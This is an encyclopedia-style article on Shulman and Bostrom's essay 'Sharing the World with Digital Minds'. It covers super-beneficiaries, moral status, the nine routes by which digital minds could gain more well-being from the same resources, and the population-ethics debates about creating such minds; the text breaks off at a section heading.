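# "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom

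## The essay, its background and its terms

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, is an essay in moral philosophy about minds that run on computer hardware. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds could gain far more well-being than humans from the same amount of energy, money or material. If so, and if a machine's well-being counts morally as a person's does, digital minds could have the stronger claim whenever they compete with humans for something scarce. The authors warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a "moral catastrophe", and that honouring those interests naively could be disastrous for humans. In much of the essay, they look for norms and institutions under which both could live well.

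Shulman and Bostrom use "digital mind" to mean a machine with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason and make its own decisions. The term covers emulations, which are software copies of human brains, and artificial minds with no biological model. Some of these would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

### Authors, institute and versions

The title page gives a single affiliation, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, and wrote the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) while working there. Shulman had already published with Bostrom on embryo selection and on races between AI developers. Interest in digital minds at the institute predated the essay. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving researcher there, mentions in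 the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* a 2006 paper by Bostrom on what happens to experience when the same computation runs several times.

Sandberg also records that in its final years the institute began a program on digital minds under the philosopher Robert Long. Rodriguez, Wiblin and Harris (2023) call it the Digital Minds Research Group in their podcast episode *Robert Long on why large language models like GPT (probably) aren't conscious*. Sandberg counts the essay among the institute's work on digital minds, but neither he nor Rodriguez, Wiblin and Harris credit it to Long's group. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but admits that an insider's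 history cannot be free of bias.

Shulman and Bostrom changed the essay's vocabulary between drafts. On 1 December 2020, Aaron Gertler posted the abstract of draft version 1.1 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with limited means. Shulman and Bostrom had put that draft online as monster.pdf, and in the abstract they gave their subject as the prospect of digital "utility monsters". In version 1.8, also dated 2020, they wrote instead of "digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". They explain that "utility monster", a term for beings with unusually great needs or unusually good lives, has an academic history but is pejorative and possibly offensive.

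The abstract of the published chapter, *Sharing the world with digital minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021), keeps the later wording. The chapter is on pages 306–326 of *Rethinking Moral Status*, edited by Steve Clarke, Hazem Zohny and Julian Savulescu and published by Oxford University Press. Version 1.8, on Bostrom's website, is still labelled a draft, so its wording may differ in places from the printed text. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024) quote a sentence from page 308 of the chapter on how fast digital minds could multiply, and it opens with the same words as in version 1.8.

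### The utility monster and the super-beneficiary

The discarded phrase comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was objecting to utilitarianism, and his objection is strongest against total utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximize the sum of well-being. He imagined a being who gains more from any sacrifice by others than they lose. Giving this being a loaf of bread raises the total, even if the giver goes hungry. The same reasoning applies to the next loaf, and to other sacrifices once the bread is gone. The theory therefore seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick found unacceptable and took as a reason to reject it.

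A defender of utilitarianism might answer that nobody can really picture such a creature, and that intuitions about it are worth little. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepted that we can hardly picture one life with millions of times the value of the best human life. But Parfit saw that the same result needs no such life. The well-being of a population is a product:

total well-being = number of beings × average well-being of each

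Nozick's monster depends on a single being having an enormous amount of well-being. An enormous population can have the same total, because a million beings whose lives are each as good as an ordinary human life contain as much well-being as one being whose life is a million times as good. We may be unable to imagine a life that good, but nothing in the concept of a population limits its size.

Shulman and Bostrom build on this. They argue that population size is only one of several ways in which digital minds might benefit more than humans from each unit of resources, and that the more such ways there are, the more likely it is that at least one will become real. They also argue that the problem arises for non-utilitarians. Someone can believe that it is always wrong to rob one person to help another and still believe that public aid, or a share of natural resources, should go to those who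 need it most. If digital minds need it most, humans can justifiably claim less, even though nobody has violated anyone's rights.

Shulman and Bostrom replace Nozick's term "utility monster" with *super-beneficiary*, which they define as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". This definition concerns the ratio of well-being gained to resources used, and it is milder than Nozick's description because it does not mention sacrifice. A super-beneficiary's flourishing would conflict with the interests of others only when resources ran short.

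In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers objected that the essay appears to conflate two ways of outweighing human interests. The essay's definition of a super-beneficiary describes an individual who turns resources into well-being more efficiently than any human could. Yet the first route to super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom list is fast reproduction, which produces many digital minds without making any one of them more efficient.

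The objection is correct about terms, although Shulman and Bostrom distinguish collective from individual benefits in their abstract. The distinction makes little difference to a total utilitarian, since the sum is the same either way. It matters much more to anyone who refuses to add up small benefits to many individuals and weigh the total against a grave loss to one. Such a person could accept that Nozick's monster would have a powerful claim, because a single individual would gain enormously, and still deny that a billion digital minds who would each gain modestly have a comparable claim merely because of their number.

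### Moral status and the super-patient

The argument so far has rested on comparing quantities of well-being, on the assumption that a unit of it matters equally whoever has it. This is an assumption about moral status. A being has moral status when its interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a stone can wrong only its owner. *Full moral status* is the equal level that people usually grant to ordinary adult humans. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), introducing the volume in which the chapter appeared, note that some people ascribe a degree of moral status to birds, reptiles and fish, that a few extend it to insects, and that people disagree about whether human foetuses, infants and severely cognitively impaired adults have full moral status.

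Shulman and Bostrom use *super-patient*, a term they credit to Daniel Dewey, for "a being with superhuman moral status". It is easy to confuse with a super-beneficiary. Suppose a relief worker has one free hour and can use it to ease the pain of either a human or a digital mind. If the digital mind is a super-beneficiary, the hour would do it more good than it would do the human. If it is a super-patient, easing its pain would matter more morally even if the hour did both of them the same amount of good.

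If a human and a digital mind have the same moral status but the digital mind's pain is ten times as intense, an hour of pain relief would spare the digital mind ten units of suffering and the human only one. The digital mind, a super-beneficiary, would then have the better claim to that hour because it has a stronger interest in the relief and gains more well-being from it.

Now suppose the pains are equally intense and equally long, so that the hour would spare either sufferer exactly one unit of suffering. The digital mind is a super-patient if it still has the better claim because a unit of its suffering counts for more than a unit of the human's.

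The second case follows a view of the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that the moral weight of an interest depends on the status of whoever has it. In its simplest form:

moral weight = moral status × strength of the interest

The human's status is set at 1, so their claim to the hour is 1 × 1 = 1 in both cases. The digital mind's claim is 10 in both, first because its pain is ten times as strong (1 × 10) and then because its status is ten times as high (10 × 1). In the first case the relief worker can point to the worse pain, a reason the human could also accept. In the second the worker has to tell the human that their pain, though identical, matters less because it is theirs. A being could also have both advantages, which would make its claim 10 × 10 = 100. Status need not work as a multiplier, and on other views higher status brings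 separate duties, or constraints on what one may do to the being.

Many philosophers reject the second case because they hold that no being can have a higher moral status than an ordinary person. Shulman and Bostrom report Kagan's reply that the psychological capacities supposed to give humans their status come in degrees, some of them beyond the human range. The disagreement is over whether status rises with these capacities or depends on passing a threshold. If a certain level of self-awareness or reasoning is enough, then everyone who reaches it has equal status, including superhuman minds. The threshold view protects equality among humans, who also differ in their capacities. But it is harder to defend for someone who ranks animals' moral status by their mental capacities, since that person must explain why the ranking stops at the human level.

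Shulman and Bostrom leave the dispute open and rely mainly on the super-beneficiary. Their argument requires only the less controversial premise that a digital mind could have moral status at least equal to a human's, so most of the essay would still hold if the case for super-patients failed.

### Well-being and consciousness

A super-beneficiary is efficient at producing well-being, which is whatever makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and the essay works with their main families of answers. On a *hedonistic* account, well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On a *preference-satisfaction* account, it consists of getting what one wants. On an *objective list* account, it consists of several goods, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship and moral virtue, at least some of which improve a life by a standard independent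 of the person's own feelings and opinions.

A woman might be happy because she believes her friends are loyal, when in fact they despise her. A hedonist would say that her life is going as well as it feels. A desire theorist would say it is going worse than she thinks, because she wants real friends and does not have them. An objective list theorist could agree that it is going badly, even if she no longer cared whether the friendship was real. Shulman and Bostrom do not choose among these accounts. They try to show that digital minds could fare better than humans on each, so that a critic cannot avoid the conclusion just by changing theories. They also consider the Aristotelian idea of flourishing as the exercise of a being's characteristic capacities, but they are less sure what a radically superhuman degree of flourishing would be.

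Shulman and Bostrom assume without argument that a suitably built AI could be conscious. They state this in a footnote in version 1.8, which refers the reader to the philosopher David Chalmers for discussion. Most specialists agree that it is at least possible in principle. The 67 experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad (2025) in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave that possibility a median probability of 90%. The claim that any existing machine is conscious is much stronger. Long, in the interview with Rodriguez and colleagues, put the chance that the language models of early 2023 were conscious well below 1%.

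The premise matters more to some parts of the essay than to others. A machine without experience has no pleasures, so for a hedonist the argument would fail. But one can ascribe preferences to a system from its goal-directed behaviour, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that Kagan takes seriously the moral status of an AI that acts as an agent without being conscious. Someone who thinks machines will never feel anything can still face the problem, but only if they accept that unfelt preferences matter morally.

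### Reception

The reviews of *Rethinking Moral Status* offer little guide to what philosophers thought of this chapter. At least two have appeared: a three-page review by Morelli (2022) in *Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics*, and one by Mosakas (2025), which Cambridge University Press published online. Morelli's abstract mentions "post-human minds" alongside chimeras, cyborgs and brain organoids but does not name the chapter, and Mosakas's review has no written abstract. Discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum was more detailed. In October, Mathers and Arb (2022) restated the essay from Shulman and Bostrom's point of view in *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, and Mathers put the criticisms in the companion post.

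Other researchers on digital minds have used the essay. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin quote its passage on copying when they warn that conscious AI systems, once built, could multiply explosively because software is easy to copy. Frank Hong has responded to the problem of super-beneficiaries with group prioritarianism, the view that added well-being counts for less the better off a group already is in total. Shulman and Bostrom themselves went on to write a broader set of "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" (2022). Others have adopted the essay's new terms. Mathers and Arb open their summary with "super-beneficiaries", and Sandberg uses both that word and "super-patients" to describe the institute's research. Several of these writers had ties to Shulman and Bostrom, however, including Sandberg and Butlin, who both worked at the institute.

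## Nine ways a digital mind could gain more well-being from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. Some apply under almost any account of well-being, while others depend on a particular one.

| Route | Source of the gain | Account of well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copying a finished mind is quick and cheap | Any |
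| Cost of living | A digital mind needs no food, housing or transport | Any |
| Subjective speed | More lived time in each calendar year | Any that measures benefits in subjective time |
| Hedonic skew | Pleasure fills more of life | Hedonistic, or a list that includes pleasure |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures are more intense than a human brain allows | Hedonistic, or a list that includes pleasure |
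| Inexpensive preferences | Desires cost almost nothing to satisfy | Preference-satisfaction |
| Preference strength | Desires are stronger than any human's | Preference-satisfaction |
| Objective goods | More knowledge, virtue, friendship and achievement | Objective list |
| Mind scale | The most efficient size for a mind may not be the human size | Any |

### Cheap lives and many copies

The simplest way is for a digital mind to need less energy to live than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving them 10 × 12 = 120 months of life between them. If a month of life were as good for a digital mind as for a human, the digital minds would gain 120 times as much well-being from the same energy. If it were only a tenth as good, they would still gain 12 times as much.

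The figures are hypothetical. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for cheap digital subsistence beyond the falling price of hardware. How hard the ratio is to achieve depends on what counts as sustaining a human. An adult's body uses roughly 100 watts, and a 120th of that is less than one watt. That would be hard to achieve, since the human brain alone uses 20 watts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. But heating, transport and manufacturing bring the total for someone in a rich country to as much as 10,000 watts. A 120th of that is about 83 watts, enough to power four human brains. On this wider count, computer chips need not be more efficient than neurons, because digital minds would save energy mainly by doing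 without houses and cars.

Reproduction is more open to objection. Once one digital mind exists, making another takes only hardware, and people will keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Mathers objects that greater numbers alone don't make any mind more efficient, and this applies to digital minds as a group too. A billion digital minds that each cost as much to keep as a human would have enormous total well-being but no advantage in efficiency.

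Shulman and Bostrom say in their abstract that mass-produced minds would together draw vast benefits "from relatively small amounts of resources". The amounts are small because each mind needs few resources to run, so this gain comes from a low cost of living rather than from reproduction. Reproduction adds a narrower saving, because a copy is mature from the start and nobody has to spend years of resources raising it. If owners delete digital minds whenever a better edition appears, many will die young although they could have lived very long, and Shulman and Bostrom think this might entitle them to extra resources. They also leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, copying adds fewer beneficiaries than it seems to.

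Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude. These are AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. If one model acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred minds. Shiller also expects each virtual friend to run for only about six hours a week, so 28 of them would run for as many hours as one mind that never stopped.

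### Speed and felt time

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. But they cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's.

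Suppose a digital mind running at human speed costs $1 a day. For $1,000 a day, someone could run a thousand such minds, or one mind a thousand times as fast. Either way the money buys a thousand subjective days, so speed adds almost nothing to the efficiency of digital minds as a group. But it lets one existing individual benefit far more. With enough money, a digital mind could live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, which no human could do. The difference matters to people who refuse to add up small benefits to many individuals, and to those with person-affecting views, who see no reason to create the other 999 minds for their own sake.

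This reasoning assumes that subjective time is the right measure of how much pleasure or pain a life contains. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025), Andreas Mogensen argues that no known account of felt duration supports this assumption. A mere belief about how long an experience lasted cannot matter, because someone who was in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five still had six minutes of pain. If subjective time matters, it must be because of how time feels as it passes, so Mogensen examines two theories of that feeling.

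According to the cognitivist theory, time seems slow when someone's thoughts run fast relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that a few seconds had seemed like five minutes. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are racing. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, but then the extra intensity is what makes it worse.

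On the quantum theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it fills more frames. Mogensen doubts that counting frames can measure pain, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible. If its unbroken experience counts as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. Mogensen's best attempt at a general explanation supposes that people are unconscious between frames, so that packing the frames more tightly fills more of the time with pain. If a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, closing every gap multiplies the pain by

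(x + y) ÷ x = 1 + y/x

With frames and gaps of equal length, this can at most double the pain. A millionfold increase would require humans to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives. And the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time, so felt time has no independent importance in this explanation.

Many people think the strongest argument on the other side is based on simulations. In Mogensen's version, probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system from birth to death, and computers replay it, once within an hour and once over decades. The simulated women have the same experiences in the same order and cannot tell whether they are in the fast or the slow replay, so their lives may seem to contain equal amounts of happiness.

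Mogensen replies that two experiences can be indistinguishable from the inside without being equally good or bad. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a steady pain for one second in one case and for two seconds in another. Each moment of the shorter pain corresponds to a moment of the longer one that feels exactly the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse. A defender of subjective time could answer that this depends on what the mind was doing. If it went through twice as many mental steps in the two seconds, the pain was longer in both clock time and subjective time. If it went through the same steps at half speed, the example is the simulation case again, and the two sides already disagree about whether the pain is worse in that case.

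If we measure happiness by the clock, the $1,000 buys one day of it for the fast mind and a thousand days in total for the thousand ordinary minds. Minds running a thousand times slower than a human might do better still. If cost kept falling in step with speed, each would get a full day of happiness for a tenth of a cent. The super-beneficiaries would then be slow minds, which many people will find harder to accept than the original assumption. Mogensen claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who believe felt time matters, not to have disproved its importance.

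### More pleasure and stronger pleasure

Hedonic skew concerns how much of a life consists of pleasure. Human pleasures and pains evolved because they led to behaviour that left more descendants, not because they made anyone happy. Hunger limits the enjoyment of food, and boredom reduces most other pleasures. The designers of a digital mind could relax these limits. Future technology could relax them in humans too, but Shulman and Bostrom expect this to have greater drawbacks, since it might require brain surgery and could destroy the patient's personal identity.

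Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of anything might get stuck repeating the same pleasure, because it would have no reason to move on. A hedonist could still call that an excellent life, but it would be a poor one on an objective list theory that values a balance of goods.

Hedonic range is more speculative, since it requires feelings that no human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom support it with an evolutionary argument. An animal caught in a fire can lose all its future offspring within seconds, but it cannot gain nearly as much that quickly by eating or mating. If the strength of a feeling reflects what is at stake, natural selection would favour pains more intense than any pleasure. A designer not constrained by natural selection might create pleasures as intense as the worst human pain.

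In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding largely accepts that fitness is easier to lose than to gain but questions what this implies about feelings. Perhaps animals seek food to relieve a craving rather than to reach a positive state. On some Epicurean views, the best possible feeling is the complete absence of pain, so there would be no superhuman bliss to engineer. The evolutionary argument may therefore explain why human pleasures are weak, but it does not show that much stronger ones are possible.

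Even if a digital mind reported such bliss, there is no agreed way to compare its pleasure with a human's. Mathers suggested that the most intense pleasure and pain might be equally intense in every conscious mind, which would rule out this route. A reader objected in the comments that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their best pleasure, and another's 40 times. If both people's worst suffering is set at −40, their best pleasures are 2 and 1, so their scales can't match at both ends. Mathers conceded that this probably refutes the simple version of the idea.

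The reader also proposed a way to make some comparisons. Engineers could copy a human brain and then alter the copy in small steps, each designed to make its feelings stronger. That might show that the final mind has stronger feelings than the original, although there may be no fact about how much stronger.

Knutsson (2017) questions the units in a 2012 blog post by Shulman on how much pleasure and pain a joule of energy could produce. Nobody could say whether a joule could produce more fear or more pride without first knowing what a unit of each is, and Knutsson thinks units of pleasure and pain are just as unclear. Knutsson does not dispute that future beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can. Knutsson also distinguishes total pleasure from intensity. The most efficient use of energy might be to produce many mild pleasures, in which case hedonic range would not matter.

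### Desires that are easy to satisfy, or very strong

If well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied, a designer could provide it with few resources by giving a digital mind desires that the world already satisfies, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would not count this, because they exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, or count only desires that a person endorses or has feelings about. Shulman and Bostrom answer that digital minds could have humanlike desires for love, knowledge and achievement and could satisfy them in virtual reality. This uses more resources, however, because a virtual friendship requires a second mind, which has to be run too.

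The trouble with preference strength is how to measure it. Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Suppose Ana likes coffee best and water least, and is indifferent between having tea and tossing a coin for coffee or water. The numbers 1 for coffee, 0.5 for tea and 0 for water describe Ana's choices. So do 1,000, 500 and 0, or 1,007, 507 and 7, since tea is always halfway between the other two. In general, if *u* describes someone's choices, so does

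a × u + b

where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number at all. Ana's choices determine neither the size of the unit nor the position of zero.

A digital mind whose favourite outcome scores 1,000 therefore does not necessarily want it a thousand times as much as Ana wants coffee. Dividing all its scores by 1,000 would not change any of its choices. We can tell from someone's choices how much they want one thing compared with another, but not how strong their wants are compared with someone else's.

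One solution is to put everyone on the same scale, for instance from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Everyone then has an equal say, and nobody can become a super-beneficiary by wanting things more. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person, and that emotional intensity would be ignored. They also consider weighting preferences by bargaining power, but think this comes too close to "might makes right". These objections are reasons to doubt particular scales, but as Mathers points out, they provide little evidence that a digital mind could have stronger desires than a human, which makes this the weakest of the nine routes.

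### Objective goods and the size of a mind

Objective list theories are more favourable to digital minds, because many of the goods on their lists have no obvious limit at the human level. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that never do wrong, that sustain more and deeper friendships than people can, and that pursue ever more elaborate plans without losing motivation. Mathers asks whether a mind that maximized one of these goods would have much of the others. This objection matters only if a good life needs balance, and even then a designer could aim for balance.

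The remaining route concerns size. Suppose a mind's welfare equals its cost raised to the power *a*. Resources *R* pay for *R/c* minds that cost *c* each, so total welfare is

(R/c) × cᵃ = R × cᵃ⁻¹

With 10,000 units to spend, the totals are:

| | 10,000 minds at 1 unit each | 100 minds at 100 units each | 1 mind at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| a = 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
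| a = 1.5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

When *a* is below 1, welfare grows more slowly than cost, so many tiny minds would produce the most welfare from the same resources, while one giant mind would produce the most if *a* is above 1. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if the relationship changed near the human scale, for example because smaller minds had no awareness and larger ones gained little from their size. Shulman and Bostrom think that would be a suspicious coincidence. They add that even if human size were ideal, human structure might not be, since much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. If *a* is below 1, insects might also already have more total welfare than humanity does.

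### Suffering and expert forecasts

Most of these routes could also lead to extreme suffering. Copying would multiply miserable minds as easily as happy ones, and fast hardware could make them experience subjective years of pain in a day. Instead of a desire that is always satisfied, a designer could create one that never is, such as a wish that there be fewer than fourteen stars. Knutsson notes that hardware for pain could be cheaper to build than hardware for pleasure, even if both ran equally efficiently. Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, adds that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete and might do the same for digital minds.

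In their survey, Caviola and Saad also asked how likely some of these outcomes are. The 67 participants, who answered in February and March 2025, included philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and people who study digital minds. Most reported some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism or AI safety, so the sample probably leans towards people who think such minds likely or important. When forecasting what would follow the first digital mind, participants had to assume it would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

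Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to individual minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%. Sceptics cited technical barriers and the lack of any commercial reason to build such minds. Some thought that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, although by the calculation above this would favour large numbers of tiny minds rather than humans. Others expected an all-or-nothing result, because even a few such minds could account for nearly all welfare.

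The median forecast of Caviola and Saad's participants was that the collective welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and that of a trillion humans within ten. So they mostly expected a very large number of digital minds, few of which would individually have an enormous capacity for welfare. This is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's argument, which defines a super-beneficiary by efficiency rather than capacity. A digital mind with ordinary human feelings would qualify if it took few enough resources to run, but it would fall far short of the survey's threshold.

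### Whether the routes could fail together

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the nine routes together make a "fairly robust case" that super-beneficiaries will become feasible. If the routes were independent and each had a 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If all nine also depended on one further assumption that had a 50% chance of being true, the figure would fall to about 43%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 50%.

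The routes' most basic shared assumption is that a computer can have well-being. The pleasure routes need conscious machines, but the preference routes might not. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that if satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, some individuals with no capacity for consciousness probably have well-being. Veit argues in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that well-being does require consciousness, in which case all nine routes would fail if machines could not be conscious. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants leaned towards Veit's view. Their median probability that a computer could have well-being without experience was 10%, though several admitted that they had hardly thought about the question.

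The routes also depend on the assumption that well-being can be compared across very different minds and added up. Without it, even the ratio of 120 to 1 measures only how many months of life the same energy can sustain, not how good those months are. The problem is least serious for an emulation of a human brain, whose feelings should be easier to compare with a human's than those of a mind with an alien design. A conscious emulation that needed far fewer resources than a person would be a super-beneficiary even if it ran no faster than a human brain and had no unusual pleasures, desires or virtues.

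## Whether to create such minds, and how to divide resources with them

If at least one of the nine routes works, humans will have to decide whether to create super-beneficiaries and how to respond if they already exist. Shulman and Bostrom treat these as separate questions, and the answers can differ. For example, a couple with one child has no duty to have another, but if they do, the second child has as strong a claim to their care as the first.

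### Good new lives and Agar's objection

Anyone who thinks that adding a good life improves the world has a strong reason to want super-beneficiaries to exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on such views, failing to create them would be an existential catastrophe, because the future would contain far less value than it could have, even if every human lived in comfort.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks we should refuse to create beings whose needs would take precedence over ours. Shulman and Bostrom cite his book *Humanity's End* (2010). In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012), Agar develops the idea of "post-persons", who have a higher moral status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom would call them super-patients. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as morality requires, and worries about what morality would then permit them to do to humans.

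Agar argues that it can now be right to sacrifice a few people to prevent a disaster, for example by sending workers to their deaths to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. It is not right to sacrifice people merely to benefit others, though we do this to monkeys in medical research. Agar suggests that humans have this protection because nobody ranks above them, so they would lose it once post-persons did. Post-persons might then be entitled to use humans in lethal experiments, and humans could expect little in return, just as doctors would not treat a rhesus monkey for Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient, even though monkeys suffered in the research behind the treatment.

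Only part of this applies to super-beneficiaries. A super-beneficiary with the same moral status as a human would not outrank anyone, so humans would keep their protection against lethal experiments. But humans would lose priority when something is scarce.

Persson (2012), in *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, replies that only morally impermissible harm would give humans a reason to prevent such beings from existing, and that morally enhanced beings are unlikely to cause it. The first claim seems too strong. Parents can count the attention their first child would lose as a reason against having a second, even though the second would do no wrong by needing care. But few people think this reason is decisive.

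Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, makes the more damaging objection that Agar considers only those who remain ordinary humans. He imagines a world with animals but no people, to which a godlike observer could add people. The animals would be worse off, but it is far from clear that adding people would be wrong, because many of them would have rich lives. Douglas also questions the comparison with monkeys. People often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, and morality might require them to compensate humans for any harm.

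Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, report a further exchange in which Persson accused Agar of bias towards humans. Agar replied with a conception of justice, drawn from John Rawls, that puts the worst off first. Humans would be the worst off in a mixed society, and Agar (2013), in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, denies that benefits to the enhanced could make up for harm to humans. But concern for the worst off can also favour creating digital minds. They could make the world so rich that the poorest human lived better than the poorest human would have without them. If no digital mind was worse off than that human, the worst off would gain.

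### Whether adding happy people makes the world better

One can also oppose creating such minds by denying that a possible being's happiness is a reason to create it. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict person-affecting view, humans have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and they have a duty not to if the new beings would harm existing people. That duty does not extend to distant generations, because building digital minds would change who meets whom and which children are born. Most of the humans who later had to share with those minds would not have existed without the decision to build them.

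Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view has unacceptable implications for climate change. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, gives figures for a similar choice. If the present generation conserves the environment, it and the future population each have 100 units of well-being. If it exploits the environment, it has 110, and a different set of future people has 50. Exploitation does not make those future people worse off, because they would never have existed under conservation. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason against exploitation, and the present generation's extra 10 units are a reason for it.

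In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers accepts that cases like this probably refute the claim that an action is good only if it makes somebody better off. But "making happy people is neutral" is a separate claim. Someone could think it better for any future people to have 100 units than 50, and still see no reason to create extra people. Mathers concludes that Shulman and Bostrom need a further argument against neutrality.

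Mathers is right about the logic, but neutrality has a drawback. Suppose that adding one person with 50 units leaves the world as good as before, and adding a different person with 100 units does too. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good, which contradicts the reason for conserving. To avoid this, a defender of neutrality must say that a world with an extra happy person is not better than, worse than, or equal to the original. Hong uses a similar argument to show that strict person-affecting views must treat many populations as incomparable.

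A weaker view gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, but the extra weight may be too small to secure humans a share of resources. If an existing human's well-being counted ten times as much as a newcomer's, but a new super-beneficiary gained 1,000 times as much from the same resources, the super-beneficiary's claim would still be 100 times as strong. In that case, humans would get a share only if the first resources they received did them far more good than later ones.

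Moral uncertainty can lead to the same result or to a compromise. Suppose someone is 90% confident that only existing humans matter and 10% confident in total utilitarianism. If a unit of resources does 1 unit of good for a human and 1,000 for a super-beneficiary, the expected values are

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 for the human

0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for the super-beneficiary

Maximizing expected value could lead someone to give everything to super-beneficiaries because of a theory they think is probably false. It also requires a common unit for the value that each theory assigns. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that uncertainty should lead us to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think that giving everything to super-beneficiaries would probably be best.

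Some asymmetric views give no weight to creating happy lives but great weight to preventing miserable ones. If a project would create a million happy digital minds and a thousand miserable ones, the happy minds would do nothing to offset the miserable ones. People who hold such a view should accept large losses for humans to avoid creating minds with enormous negative welfare. Other asymmetric views require that the future as a whole contain at least as much happiness as suffering. On those views, super-beneficiaries could be valuable because their happiness would offset suffering that nobody managed to prevent.

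### What humans would owe them

Once super-beneficiaries exist, the doubts about creating people no longer apply, because they are now people whose lives can go better or worse. Shulman and Bostrom think simple utilitarianism then clearly implies that, if everyone complies with it, humans should transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them.

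This usually conflicts with deontological theories, which judge actions partly by duties and rights and not only by results. Under these theories, giving away one's own possessions is admirable but optional, and taking other people's to give to someone needier is wrong. Mathers is less sure that such theories require so little, and mentions a paper arguing that contractualism, usually classed as deontological, requires as much giving as utilitarianism. Mathers had not read the paper, and guesses that its argument would not apply here because super-beneficiaries are unlikely to face death or serious suffering without human help. That guess may be wrong, because if owners routinely delete outdated digital minds, a transfer that pays for more computing time could save a life.

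But deontologists often insist on equal treatment in public spending and voting. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans and far outnumber them, equal treatment could leave humans with little money or power unless something justifies privileging humans.

### Hong's replacement argument

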